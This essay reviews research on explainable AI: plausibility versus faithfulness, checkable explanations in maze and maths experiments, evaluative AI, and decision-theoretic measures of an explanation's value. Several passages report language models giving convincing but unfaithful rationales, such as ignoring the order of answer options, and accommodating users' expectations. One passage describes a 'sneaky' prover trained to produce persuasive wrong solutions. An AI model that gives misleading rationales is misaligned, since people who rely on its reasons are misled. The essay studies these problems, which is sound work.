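Jin and colleagues distinguish trust in one piece of advice from trust in the whole system, and they accept that plausible explanations increase trust in the advice. In their study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from scans, first alone and then with an AI's advice and a heatmap. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their own judgement. The median rating was 7 when a surgeon's final decision agreed with the AI and 4 when it didn't. But surgeons who had already reached the AI's answer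 had reason to find its heatmap sensible, so the difference doesn't show that the heatmaps persuaded anyone. Jin and colleagues adjusted for how easy each case was, but this adjustment doesn't rule out that possibility.

They expect trust in the system to collapse when users discover that a plausible explanation accompanied a wrong answer. They infer this from general theories of trust and didn't measure it. Users who never discover the error may keep trusting the system. Jin and colleagues reply that trust won this way is unethical and can't make the person and the AI together better than either alone.

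They prove the second claim in a simple model where the person either accepts the AI's answer or gives their own. Suppose explanations are just as plausible when the AI is wrong as when it is right. People will then accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, so the pair's accuracy will be a weighted average of the person's and the AI's. If a loan officer is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time and the officer accepts 60% of its advice, the pair is right in 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76% of cases. More persuasive explanations can raise this towards 80% but never above it.

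To do better together than either the officer or the model alone, the officer has to accept right advice more often than wrong advice. If the officer accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, the pair reaches about 87% accuracy, provided that the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Real people don't decide this neatly, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and may treat the AI's answer as one option among several.

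Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans and found that methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations, which they define as plausible explanations of wrong answers. This follows partly from the definition, but it is still a problem, because a method that makes every explanation more plausible does so for wrong answers too.

If developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model itself until its explanations look more human, the model may learn to use better evidence and make fewer errors. This would improve the model's predictions but not the method for explaining them.

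### Plausibility as a check on the model's grounds

The best defence of plausibility limits it to helping clinicians check whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence. Agarwal and colleagues consider this check especially useful when the advice is unexpected. Jin and colleagues accept this use. They compare explanations to statistical tests, which help scientists decide whether the data support a hypothesis and should not be designed to favour a particular answer. An explanation can serve as such a check only if it is faithful and has not been tuned to please the clinician.

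The check also works only if wrong answers come with less plausible explanations than right ones, and current methods are poor at this. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues found no statistical difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another study, which tested 16 explanation methods on brain scans, they found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between the plausibility of an explanation and the quality of the model's decision. Experts can also wrongly reject a prediction because the reasons for it are unfamiliar. If a model has found a real sign of disease that medicine doesn't yet recognise, a faithful explanation of its prediction will look implausible.

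Agarwal and colleagues offer a different defence, using an example from teaching in which they say plausibility matters more than faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! (five factorial) is best served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorised the answer. This example supports truth and understandability more than plausibility, because the student needs a derivation that is correct and easy to follow, and a convincing one with a mistake in it would teach the wrong thing.

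### Why language models tend to sound convincing

Language models produce plausible explanations even when no developer has set out to reward plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, so their explanations resemble the ones people give. Developers then train them on human feedback, which makes them more likely to give the kinds of response that people rate highly. People can judge whether an explanation sounds coherent, but they can't see how the model reached its answer, so they have no direct way to reward faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues consider this "effectively equivalent to optimizing for plausibility" and suspect that it can work against faithfulness. They didn't test this, for example by comparing models trained with and without human feedback.

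They give an example of such a tendency. Someone asks a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chooses B and explains that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, the model chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders don't usually take throws. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who saw only one, and neither mentions the order of the options.

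Later work is more encouraging in one respect, because the self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested did carry some real information about the models. But the AI experts whom Meske and colleagues interviewed also worried that generative AI tends to accommodate its users and may embellish its answers. This matters for the kind of dialogue that Miller's survey favours, because each follow-up question gives the model more evidence of what the user expects to hear. A conversation might therefore bring the model's explanations closer to the user's beliefs as well as making them clearer. Developers could test for this by changing only the opinion the user expresses and checking whether the model's stated reasons change too.

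## The case for explanations that people can check

A loan officer can sometimes check whether a model's advice is right, even though they may never find out whether its stated reasons are its real ones. Fok and co-author Daniel Weld argue that this check is what matters when someone has to decide a case. In their theory, an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. They limit the claim to decisions about single cases and accept that people who debug or audit models need explanations for other reasons.

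### Why a path through a maze helps

Their main example is a maze. An AI tells the user whether the maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and the user decides whether to agree. Without an explanation, the user can only trust the AI or solve the maze, and solving it makes the advice pointless. If the AI also highlights its route, the user can follow it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

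Explanations that people can check can help even when the AI is worse at the task than the user. Suppose the task is to find a route through each of 100 mazes. The user can solve 70 alone, and the AI draws a valid route for 60. The user accepts those 60 and tries the other 40 unaided. If those 40 are no harder for the user than the rest, the user solves 28 of them, which brings the total to 88.

Fok and Weld compare the highlighted route to a certificate in computer science, which is a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was hard to find. Their example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. With known methods, the time needed to find such a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one requires looking at each link only once. The comparison is loose because a computer can solve an ordinary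 maze quickly, but for a person, finding a route through a large maze still takes much more effort than checking one.

Checking the AI's route can confirm that the maze has a solution, but it can't rule one out. If the route goes through a wall, the user knows only that the AI made a mistake and still has to search. Changing the question slightly can also remove the benefit. If the user must say which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld predict that a route to the recommended exit won't help much, because the user would have to find the other two routes to compare them. They expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, although the user would have to trust that each route was the shortest.

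Highlighted words in a film review are much less useful than a highlighted route. In another of their examples, a review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, and an AI wrongly labels it positive. If the AI highlights the praise, the user sees real evidence for the label and has to read the whole review to discover that it is wrong, which is the task the AI was meant to help with. If the AI highlights an irrelevant word, the user learns that it had a poor reason, but must still read the review because the label may be right. Highlighting works better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm as his birthplace answers the question, and the user can ignore the rest of the article.

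Psychologists have found something similar in groups of people. When members can demonstrate a solution to one another, as with maths puzzles, the group needs only one member with the right answer. On matters of judgement, members have to reach agreement some other way. Fok and Weld treat loan applications and predictions of reoffending as matters of judgement, so their theory implies that explanations of any kind will rarely help a loan officer and a model do better together than either would alone.

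### Twenty-nine results, and who decided what counts as checkable

Fok and Weld compared the theory with published experiments. For each of 29 combinations of a study and a task, they recorded whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Result | Entries | Entries where the explanation enabled verification |
|---|---|---|
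| Together they did better than either alone | 5 | 5 |
| They did better than either alone, but also did so with only advice and confidence scores | 3 | 0 |
| They did not do better than either alone | 21 | 0 |

The five successes involved trivia questions, factual questions about Wikipedia articles, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Most of the 21 failures involved feature attributions for tasks such as predicting income, reoffending, or loan repayment.

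The match is perfect, which is a reason for caution. Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the results of the experiments were public. An explanation that helped people will tend to look checkable in hindsight, so their coding may partly reflect the results it is meant to explain. In two of the experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written rationales. Fok and Weld coded the rationales as checkable in the experiment that succeeded, where they were interactive, and as not checkable in the one that failed. Interaction may well make checking easier, but their table has no separate measure of that.

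The theory still has content, because much of the coding is uncontroversial and the prediction about the three exits could turn out to be false. For example, a list of feature weights can't show whether a defendant will reoffend. In a fairer test, people who don't know the results would rate how checkable each explanation is. An even better test would vary how easy an explanation is to check while keeping its content the same.

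### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 online participants solved mazes with an AI's help. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one. Its suggestions were right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Overreliance was the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

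The researchers hypothesized that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefits. Since accepting advice takes no effort, they expected people to check it only if checking took much less effort than doing the task themselves. In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of different sizes. Highlighted routes made no clear difference in the small mazes (10 × 10), which people can easily solve alone, or in the medium mazes (25 × 25), where the researchers had predicted one. In the large mazes (50 × 50), the routes reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, increased accuracy compared with suggestions alone.

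The second experiment is the most relevant to the theory. Participants received the route as a list of written directions ("left, up, right, up") instead of a highlighted line on the maze. The two formats gave the same kind of information, but the directions were much harder to follow. People overrelied on the AI more with the written directions than with the highlighted line, and about as much as people who had no explanation.

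In the third experiment, the part of the route beyond a wall appeared in blue. None of the participants who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 of them, and the blue line made the error hard to miss. This suggests that people reject advice they know to be wrong, but it is little evidence of whether they would check for themselves.

The last two experiments tested the benefits. People overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Participants were also willing to give up more of their reward for an explanation when the maze was harder, and more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

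In an earlier version of the study, the researchers used questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They later concluded that the task had been too easy, because many participants had skimmed the passage for the answer. That conclusion fits their hypothesis, but they reached it only after seeing the results. If it is right, Fok and Weld's theory needs the qualification that an explanation must also save people effort, because the highlights were easy to verify and still didn't help much.

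Mazes are a favourable test for checkable explanations because they are low-stakes puzzles with definite answers, and because the researchers designed the explanations so that every wrong suggestion contained a visible mistake. When an AI gives a loan officer a wrong suggestion, the explanation might not contain a mistake the officer can see.

### Making solutions easier to check

Presentation affects how well people can check language models too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to judge solutions to school maths problems and find the faulty step in any that were wrong. Participants detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text and 85.6% when the same steps appeared as an interactive diagram. They also took 58 seconds per problem with the diagram, instead of 65 with text. The solutions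 came from a pool of 450 flawed and only 50 correct ones, so the experiment is better evidence of how well people catch errors than of how well they accept sound reasoning.

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why this might be necessary. When the researchers trained a model only to get maths problems right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging solutions from a less optimised model.

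Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round has two stages.

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.

The verifier then trains on the sneaky solutions in the next round. The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could produce. In practice, the researchers could only approximate both.

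Training rewards the helpful prover for being convincing but penalizes it for convincing wrong answers, which distinguishes the method from the practice of rewarding plausibility that Jin and colleagues warned against. The sneaky prover keeps searching for convincing wrong answers so that the verifier can learn to spot them. The method depends on knowing the right answers during training, so it would be hard to use for questions that nobody can settle.

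After this training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions just as well as they could judge the original model's. However, the method improved the prover's accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check. On school maths problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, the solver and translator together got 56.9%, and a single model trained on the ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee suspect that the single model did badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They used small models and didn't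 test whether people found the translations easier to check.

They call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same answer as the solver, even if it reveals nothing about how the solver found that answer. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define legibility without considering how the prover reasoned. Both teams in effect prioritize checkable answers over accurate accounts of the model, as Fok and Weld do.

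### Two ways to grade reliance

In the maze experiments, accepting a wrong suggestion counted as overreliance on the AI. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which assesses whether the person's policy is to follow whoever is likelier to be right, themselves or the AI.

In one of their examples, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and follows the AI, which turns out to be wrong. This is overreliance under the outcome-graded definition but appropriate under the strategy-graded one, since over 100,000 such cases the AI would make about one error and the person about 40,000.

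The strategy-graded definition seems fairer to the person but is harder to apply, because someone has to estimate how well the AI and the person will do. That estimate depends on what information they use. They might go by the AI's track record, or by features of the case, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The advice itself can also be informative, for instance if the AI rarely raises false alarms. Fok and Weld think an explanation seldom adds to these sources unless it lets the person verify the advice. A decision theorist would object that a clue can improve a decision without settling it, and Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree.

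The two definitions agree when people can check advice completely, because they know whether it is right before acting on it. The definitions can differ considerably in lending, where one of two identical applicants may repay and the other default, so overreliance isn't necessarily a sign of poor judgement.

### Arguments to weigh instead of advice to check

The officer still has to decide about loans that nobody can verify in advance. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes help that doesn't depend on verifying a recommendation, because the AI needn't give one. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller thinks current systems behave like Bluster and should behave more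 like Prudence, an approach Miller calls "evaluative AI".

Under this approach, a loan officer inclined to approve an application might see that the applicant's savings support approval and one year of credit history counts against it. The officer could then ask the same about refusal or a smaller loan. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that contrastive explanations, which Miller's earlier survey had favoured, can make this worse because they only justify the machine's choice. Skilled decision-makers tend to form a few hypotheses and look for evidence for and against each.

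Miller recommends this for infrequent medium- and high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options, not for every decision. It takes more effort. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster, but people may choose differently when they have work to do. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, cautions that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

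Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI* with a method called weight of evidence. It scores each fact by how much more likely it would be if a hypothesis were true than if it were false, so a fact can count for or against the hypothesis. Participants made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with recommendations. They also relied less on the AI, and were slightly more likely to rely on it too little.

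*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested a related approach, in which the AI did give an answer but people also saw arguments for and against it. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an Indian entrance exam. They knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The table gives the results, with acceptance rates for wrong answers calculated from the reported accuracy.

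| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. A summary of the model's reasoning had the same effects, but smaller. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, was 40.9% with two-sided arguments and 47.3% with the answer alone, where random guessing would give 50%. Each group had only 25 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even the best group judged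 only about 60% of answers correctly, which somewhat supports Fok and Weld's pessimism about tasks where people can't verify the advice.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Elize Herrewijnen and colleagues apply similar thinking to self-explanations. They want researchers to judge these by whether they are actionable, as well as plausible and faithful. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument for the decision-maker to evaluate, and restricting some models to producing arguments instead of decisions. A medical model might present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. Several models could also produce arguments for different views. This position paper reports no experiments, but it proposes some, such as measuring whether self-explanations improve accuracy or reduce harmful overrides of good advice.

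### When is it safe to act on an unfaithful explanation?

Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", whereas Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to a single decision. Both claims are too general, because faithfulness matters to a decision only when the right action depends on how the model reached its answer.

An explanation that people can check can help them even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. An AI that solves a maze might have remembered the exit and drawn the route afterwards, but a route that crosses no walls still leads out. The same is true of a sum that a user can work through, a fact in a trusted source, or a payslip that shows an income below the bank's limit. Fok and Weld are right about these tasks, because the person relies on the evidence and not on any claim about the model.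 Palod and colleagues' experiment also supports Fok and Weld's view. A different model wrote the two-sided arguments after the answer existed, so they didn't describe how the first model had reached it, yet they seem to have helped.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are right when the action depends on what the model actually did. The applicant who plans to build up a credit history needs the real reasons for the refusal, and so does an auditor looking for discrimination. An officer who can't verify a risk score needs to know what it was actually based on to decide how much weight to give it, since a score based on repayment records deserves more weight than one based on a postcode. Fok and Weld themselves accept that faithful explanations may help repeat users learn what a model can do.

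The rule Herrewijnen and colleagues propose is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They say the value of self-explanations as arguments doesn't come from showing how the model reached its conclusion, which suggests that an unfaithful self-explanation could still be useful. They also consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for self-explanations, so anyone who followed the rule strictly would struggle to show that any self-explanation was safe to act on.

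Their medical example falls between the two kinds of task. A doctor can check that a test result cited for a diagnosis is in the patient's record and supports that diagnosis, so the argument is useful whether or not it reflects the model's computation. But the doctor can't easily tell whether the model has left out a result that points the other way. If the system also recommends a diagnosis, the doctor may assume the recommendation is based on the cited results and give it more weight than it deserves, so the explanation needs to be faithful as well as checkable. If the system only sets out evidence for and against each diagnosis, faithfulness matters less than whether the evidence is accurate and includes everything important.

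## The case for judging explanations by the decisions they improve

If the need for faithfulness depends on the decision, the same may be true of every other property. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guo and colleagues take the view that all properties of an explanation, including faithfulness, robustness and clarity, matter only as far as they help someone decide better.

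SHAP is popular partly because of a proof that it is the only explanation method of its kind with certain attractive formal properties. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a doctor or loan officer who sees SHAP scores will make better decisions. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, therefore asks anyone who proposes an explanation method to name a task that it improves and to say how they expect people to use it.

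### Writing down the decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman borrow their definitions from decision theory. A decision task has these parts:

- The **state** is the unknown fact on which the quality of the decision depends, such as whether a patient has a disease.
- The **action** is what the decision-maker chooses, such as whether to do a biopsy.
- The **utility** is a score for each combination of action and state.
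- The **signal** is what the decision-maker sees before choosing. It includes the features of the case, the model's prediction and any explanation.

Evaluators also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state.

In their biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Skipping it scores a fixed amount, here 0.5, because nobody finds out whether the disease was present. A biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the risk of disease is above 50%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four equally common types of patient.

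| Patient type | Risk of disease | Average score with a biopsy | Score without one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 0.5 | Biopsy |
| B | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Biopsy |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | No biopsy |
| D | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | No biopsy |

The central quantity is R, the best average score anyone could achieve with a given signal. To calculate it, an evaluator works out the probability of each state given each value of the signal, picks the action with the highest expected utility for that value, and averages those expected utilities across the signal's values. In symbols, R(V) = E[max over a of E(u(a, s) | v)], where V is the signal, v its value, a the action, s the state and u the utility.

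Someone who knows only that 40% of patients have the disease would score 0.4 by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.5 by doing none, so the best policy is to do none. Someone who can tell all four types apart does biopsies only on A and B and scores (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.6. Nobody with the same information can expect to average more than that, because the features don't resolve the remaining uncertainty about who has the disease.

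### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value of explanation is the difference between these two scores, in this case 0.1. The name is odd because the number is the same for every explanation. Hullman defends this result in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, arguing that the task determines the best possible score and an explanation can at most help someone reach it. If knowing everything about each patient raised the best score only from 0.5 to 0.51, we would learn little about the explanations being tested from a disappointing experiment.

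Evaluators can also ask how much information an explanation carries by itself. Suppose an explanation only separates type D from the other three types, which have an average risk of about 53%. Someone who saw nothing else would biopsy all three and score (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.525. The explanation alone is worth 0.025, and the other 0.075 has to come from the patient's features.

Guo and colleagues made the same calculation with hospital records and chest X-rays. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without information about individual patients. On their own, similar cases carried more information than LIME or SHAP scores, but every explanation carried far less than the features. Guo and colleagues warn that this ranking may not match how useful the explanations are in practice, since people rarely see an explanation without the case.

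The human-complementary value measures how much useful information people's decisions don't already reflect. A doctor who overlooks type B and does biopsies only on type A would score (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.575. An ideal reasoner who saw only the doctor's decisions could do no better. If the reasoner also saw the features, it would score 0.6, so the human-complementary value is 0.025, the quarter of the theoretic value that the doctor doesn't already capture.

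In a house-pricing example, knowing a house's features reduced an ideal reasoner's pricing error by 24.2 percentage points when the reasoner knew nothing else about the house, but by only 9 points when it already knew a person's estimate. The human estimates already contained most of what the features could contribute.

This measure can understate how much help people need. Suppose an estate agent's estimates are always exactly 20% too high. An ideal reasoner could correct them perfectly, so the human-complementary value would be zero, even though the agent uses the information badly and overprices every house.

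Finally, the behavioural value is the effect of giving people the explanation, which evaluators measure with an experiment. If an explanation draws the attention of the doctor to type B, and the doctor starts doing biopsies on those patients, the score rises from 0.575 to 0.6, a gain of 0.025. But if the explanation alarms the doctor into doing biopsies on type C as well, the score falls to 0.525. The gain can also exceed the theoretic value. A doctor who does biopsies on everyone scores 0.4, which is worse than someone who chooses sensibly with no information, and would gain 0.2 by learning to choose correctly.

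| Who decides | Who gets a biopsy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with no information about individual patients | Nobody | 0.5 |
| Someone who sees only the explanation that separates type D | A, B and C | 0.525 |
| A doctor who overlooks type B | A | 0.575 |
| The same doctor, after an explanation draws attention to type B | A and B | 0.6 |

Guo and colleagues recommend checking first whether the task contains useful information, then whether people are missing some of it, and only then whether the explanation improves their decisions. The first two checks need data but no new experiment, so they can save researchers from running an expensive study on a task where explanations have little chance of helping.

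### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

One of their results is that an explanation computed from the features and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both.

This is because such a method always produces the same explanation from the same features and prediction. Two patients who look identical to the reasoner therefore receive identical explanations, so the reasoner can't learn anything new from the explanation about which of them is ill. The estimated risk, the best action and its expected score all stay the same. The explanation can't lower the score either, because the reasoner can ignore it.

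The same reasoning applies to the prediction itself. An ideal reasoner who sees all of the model's inputs doesn't need the model, because they already know how often each combination of features occurs with disease. Real doctors don't know this, which is the main reason for giving them a model.

An explanation of this kind is therefore valuable only because people have limits. Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of imperfect decision-maker.

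A misinformed person gets an imprecise version of the features. The doctor may overlook type B because B and C look alike on a scan. Their average risk is 40%, so biopsying neither is sensible given what the doctor can see. An explanation that highlights a faint shadow found only in type B would let the doctor tell them apart. It helps if noticing the shadow takes less effort than studying the whole scan.

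A misoptimizing person knows the risks but sometimes chooses the worse option, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation might help this person judge how likely the prediction is to be right and how much to rely on it. For example, they could compare the model's importance scores with their own beliefs about what matters. This is the plausibility check discussed earlier, and it has the same weaknesses here.

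Someone who knows nothing about the disease or the model's track record can't tell from a list of importance scores whether to accept the prediction. They need direct information about whether it is right, such as that the model is correct in 80% of cases like this one. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count uncertainty estimates as explanations.

The result assumes that the decision-maker sees everything the model saw. If the loan officer's screen doesn't show the applicant's postcode, an explanation that mentions it adds information, even for an ideal reasoner. A system that retrieves a payslip the officer didn't have also adds information.

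### What random heatmaps did for accuracy

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from an experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Online workers each read 20 hotel reviews, decided whether each was genuine or fake, and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Each group had about 80 workers. Workers without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time.

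Some workers saw only the model's answer. Others also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the greatest weight in the model, or two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw a random heatmap, which shaded words chosen at random. In the reanalysis, these additions raised accuracy compared with showing the model's answer alone, for which Lai and Tan reported 61.9% accuracy.

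| Added to the model's answer | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of the model's most important words | 0.10 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 |
| Random heatmap | 0.07 |

The random heatmap contained no information about the model, but it gave about 70% of the benefit of the real one. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had made this point with an imaginary system whose highlights secretly signalled whether the model was right, a signal the random heatmaps lacked.

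The real heatmaps probably helped by making people follow the model more often. Workers agreed with the model 78.7% of the time when they saw real heatmaps and 73.4% of the time when they saw random ones. The model was right 87% of the time, so if workers had followed its right and wrong answers equally often, those who saw real heatmaps would have been correct in 0.787 × 87 + 0.213 × 13 = 71% of cases, close to the 72.5% they achieved. The same calculation gives 67% for random heatmaps. This four-point gap is at least as large as the advantage of the real heatmaps in the table, so that advantage needn't mean they helped anyone spot errors.

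Lai and Tan are more optimistic. They take the extra trust in real heatmaps as a sign that people got something useful from the highlighted words. Perhaps they did, but of the two groups, only workers with random heatmaps were significantly more likely to follow right answers than wrong ones.

Following the model more often helped in this task because the model was much better at it than the workers. If the model had been wrong more than half the time, the same increase in trust would have made their decisions worse. An explanation's measured value therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a bank that replaces its model can't assume that the old result still holds. When people would do best simply to follow the advice, anything that persuades them to follow it will look valuable, so the experiment doesn't show that faithfulness is useless.

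A simpler method also gave this benefit. Workers who saw the model's answer and a true statement that the model was about 87% accurate scored 74.6%, slightly more than those who saw real heatmaps. But accuracy statements need care, because workers also followed the model more when the researchers falsely said it was only 50% accurate than when they gave no figure. Adding that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" removed most of that increase.

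Half of the reviews in the dataset were fake, so guessing would score about 50%, while an ideal reasoner could at least copy the model and score 87%. The framework's theoretic value was therefore at least 0.37, which left plenty of room for help. Yet even with real heatmaps, workers still scored more than 14 points below the model they were meant to supervise.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The explanations had almost no effect beyond that of the model's advice. A developer who had seen only the results for hotel reviews might have concluded that highlighting words improves decisions about text.

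### When the decision is about the model

The framework applies to decisions about language models as well as decisions about patients or loans. Guo and colleagues set up an audit in which the unknown state was whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. They trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The auditor saw a prompt and one model's response to it, and had to decide whether to flag that model.

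Some auditors also saw an explanation from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns. The explanation listed up to five of the most important patterns, with a short description of each. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote the descriptions and also stood in for the human auditors, so the audit can show how to apply the method but not whether the explanations would help people.

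The instructions to Qwen3-14B also differed, in that only the version with explanations told it that it was a security analyst. A difference in performance might be partly due to that sentence. In an experiment on people, researchers would try to keep everything except the explanation the same.

Audits also show a limit of the proof about ideal reasoners. The proof holds when the reasoner is deciding about a patient and the explanation depends only on that patient's features and the prediction. An auditor, however, may want to know whether a bank's model uses postcodes. Two models may refuse the same applicant, one because of her postcode and the other because of her short credit history. The features and the prediction are identical, but a faithful explanation would differ between the models, so even an ideal reasoner could learn from it which model the bank is using.

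This gives faithfulness a clear role in a framework where it is otherwise optional. When the state is a fact about the model, an unfaithful explanation is false evidence about that fact.

### Does an explanation have to be checkable?

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely helps with a decision unless it lets the person verify the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues object that only uninformed people need an explanation that directly indicates whether the advice is right. Someone who knows a little about the task can benefit from a hint that makes the features easier to use.

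The objection leaves out the part of Guo and co-authors' theory that covers indirect help. A highlighted route adds no information to the maze, so an ideal reasoner would have no use for it. It helps people indirectly, because following a route takes less effort than finding one. Checkable explanations therefore fit the theory.

The two sides also use different measures of success. The hotel study doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, even though its heatmaps raised accuracy without letting workers verify whether a review was fake. Fok and Weld's claim is about complementary performance, which means a person and a model together do better than either alone. Workers with heatmaps did better than they would have alone but much worse than the model, and Fok and Weld's table lists the study as a failure on both verification and complementary performance. They expect explanations to raise accuracy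 in such cases, because people trust explained advice more and the model is more accurate than people are.

A fairer test needs an explanation that produces complementary performance without establishing whether the advice is right, and the biopsy task can provide one. Suppose the AI reads only scans and can recognise type B but misses type A, which the doctor identifies from a physical examination. The AI alone would biopsy only type B and score (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.525. The doctor alone scores 0.575. If the AI highlights the shadow that marks type B, and the doctor knows what it means, the doctor will biopsy both types and score 0.6, which is better than either alone.

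The doctor has confirmed only that a biopsy is the better bet, not that these patients are ill, since 40% of type B patients are healthy. If verification means establishing that the diagnosis is correct, the example refutes Fok and Weld. They could reply that verification is a matter of degree and that confirming the better bet is enough. That reply is reasonable and fits their preference for judging reliance by strategy instead of outcome. But their theory rules out less as they count more kinds of partial evidence as verification.

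An invented example shows only that something can happen, and the published experiments in their table contain no clear case of it happening. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, where they changed SHAP to highlight information that people's own judgements tend to miss. People who saw these explanations with the AI's predictions reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP. This supports the idea that explanations should make up for what people overlook. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the study measured improvement over people's unaided decisions, which is easier to achieve than outperforming both the person and the AI.

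### Who knows the truth, and who sets the score?

An evaluator can't calculate any of the three values without knowing what the right decision would have been, and banks never learn this about the applicants they refuse. Guo and colleagues had a similar problem in the hospital example, so they inferred who had heart trouble from blood tests and what doctors would have decided from labels on radiology reports. Their result of 0.12 therefore depends on how accurate those inferences are.

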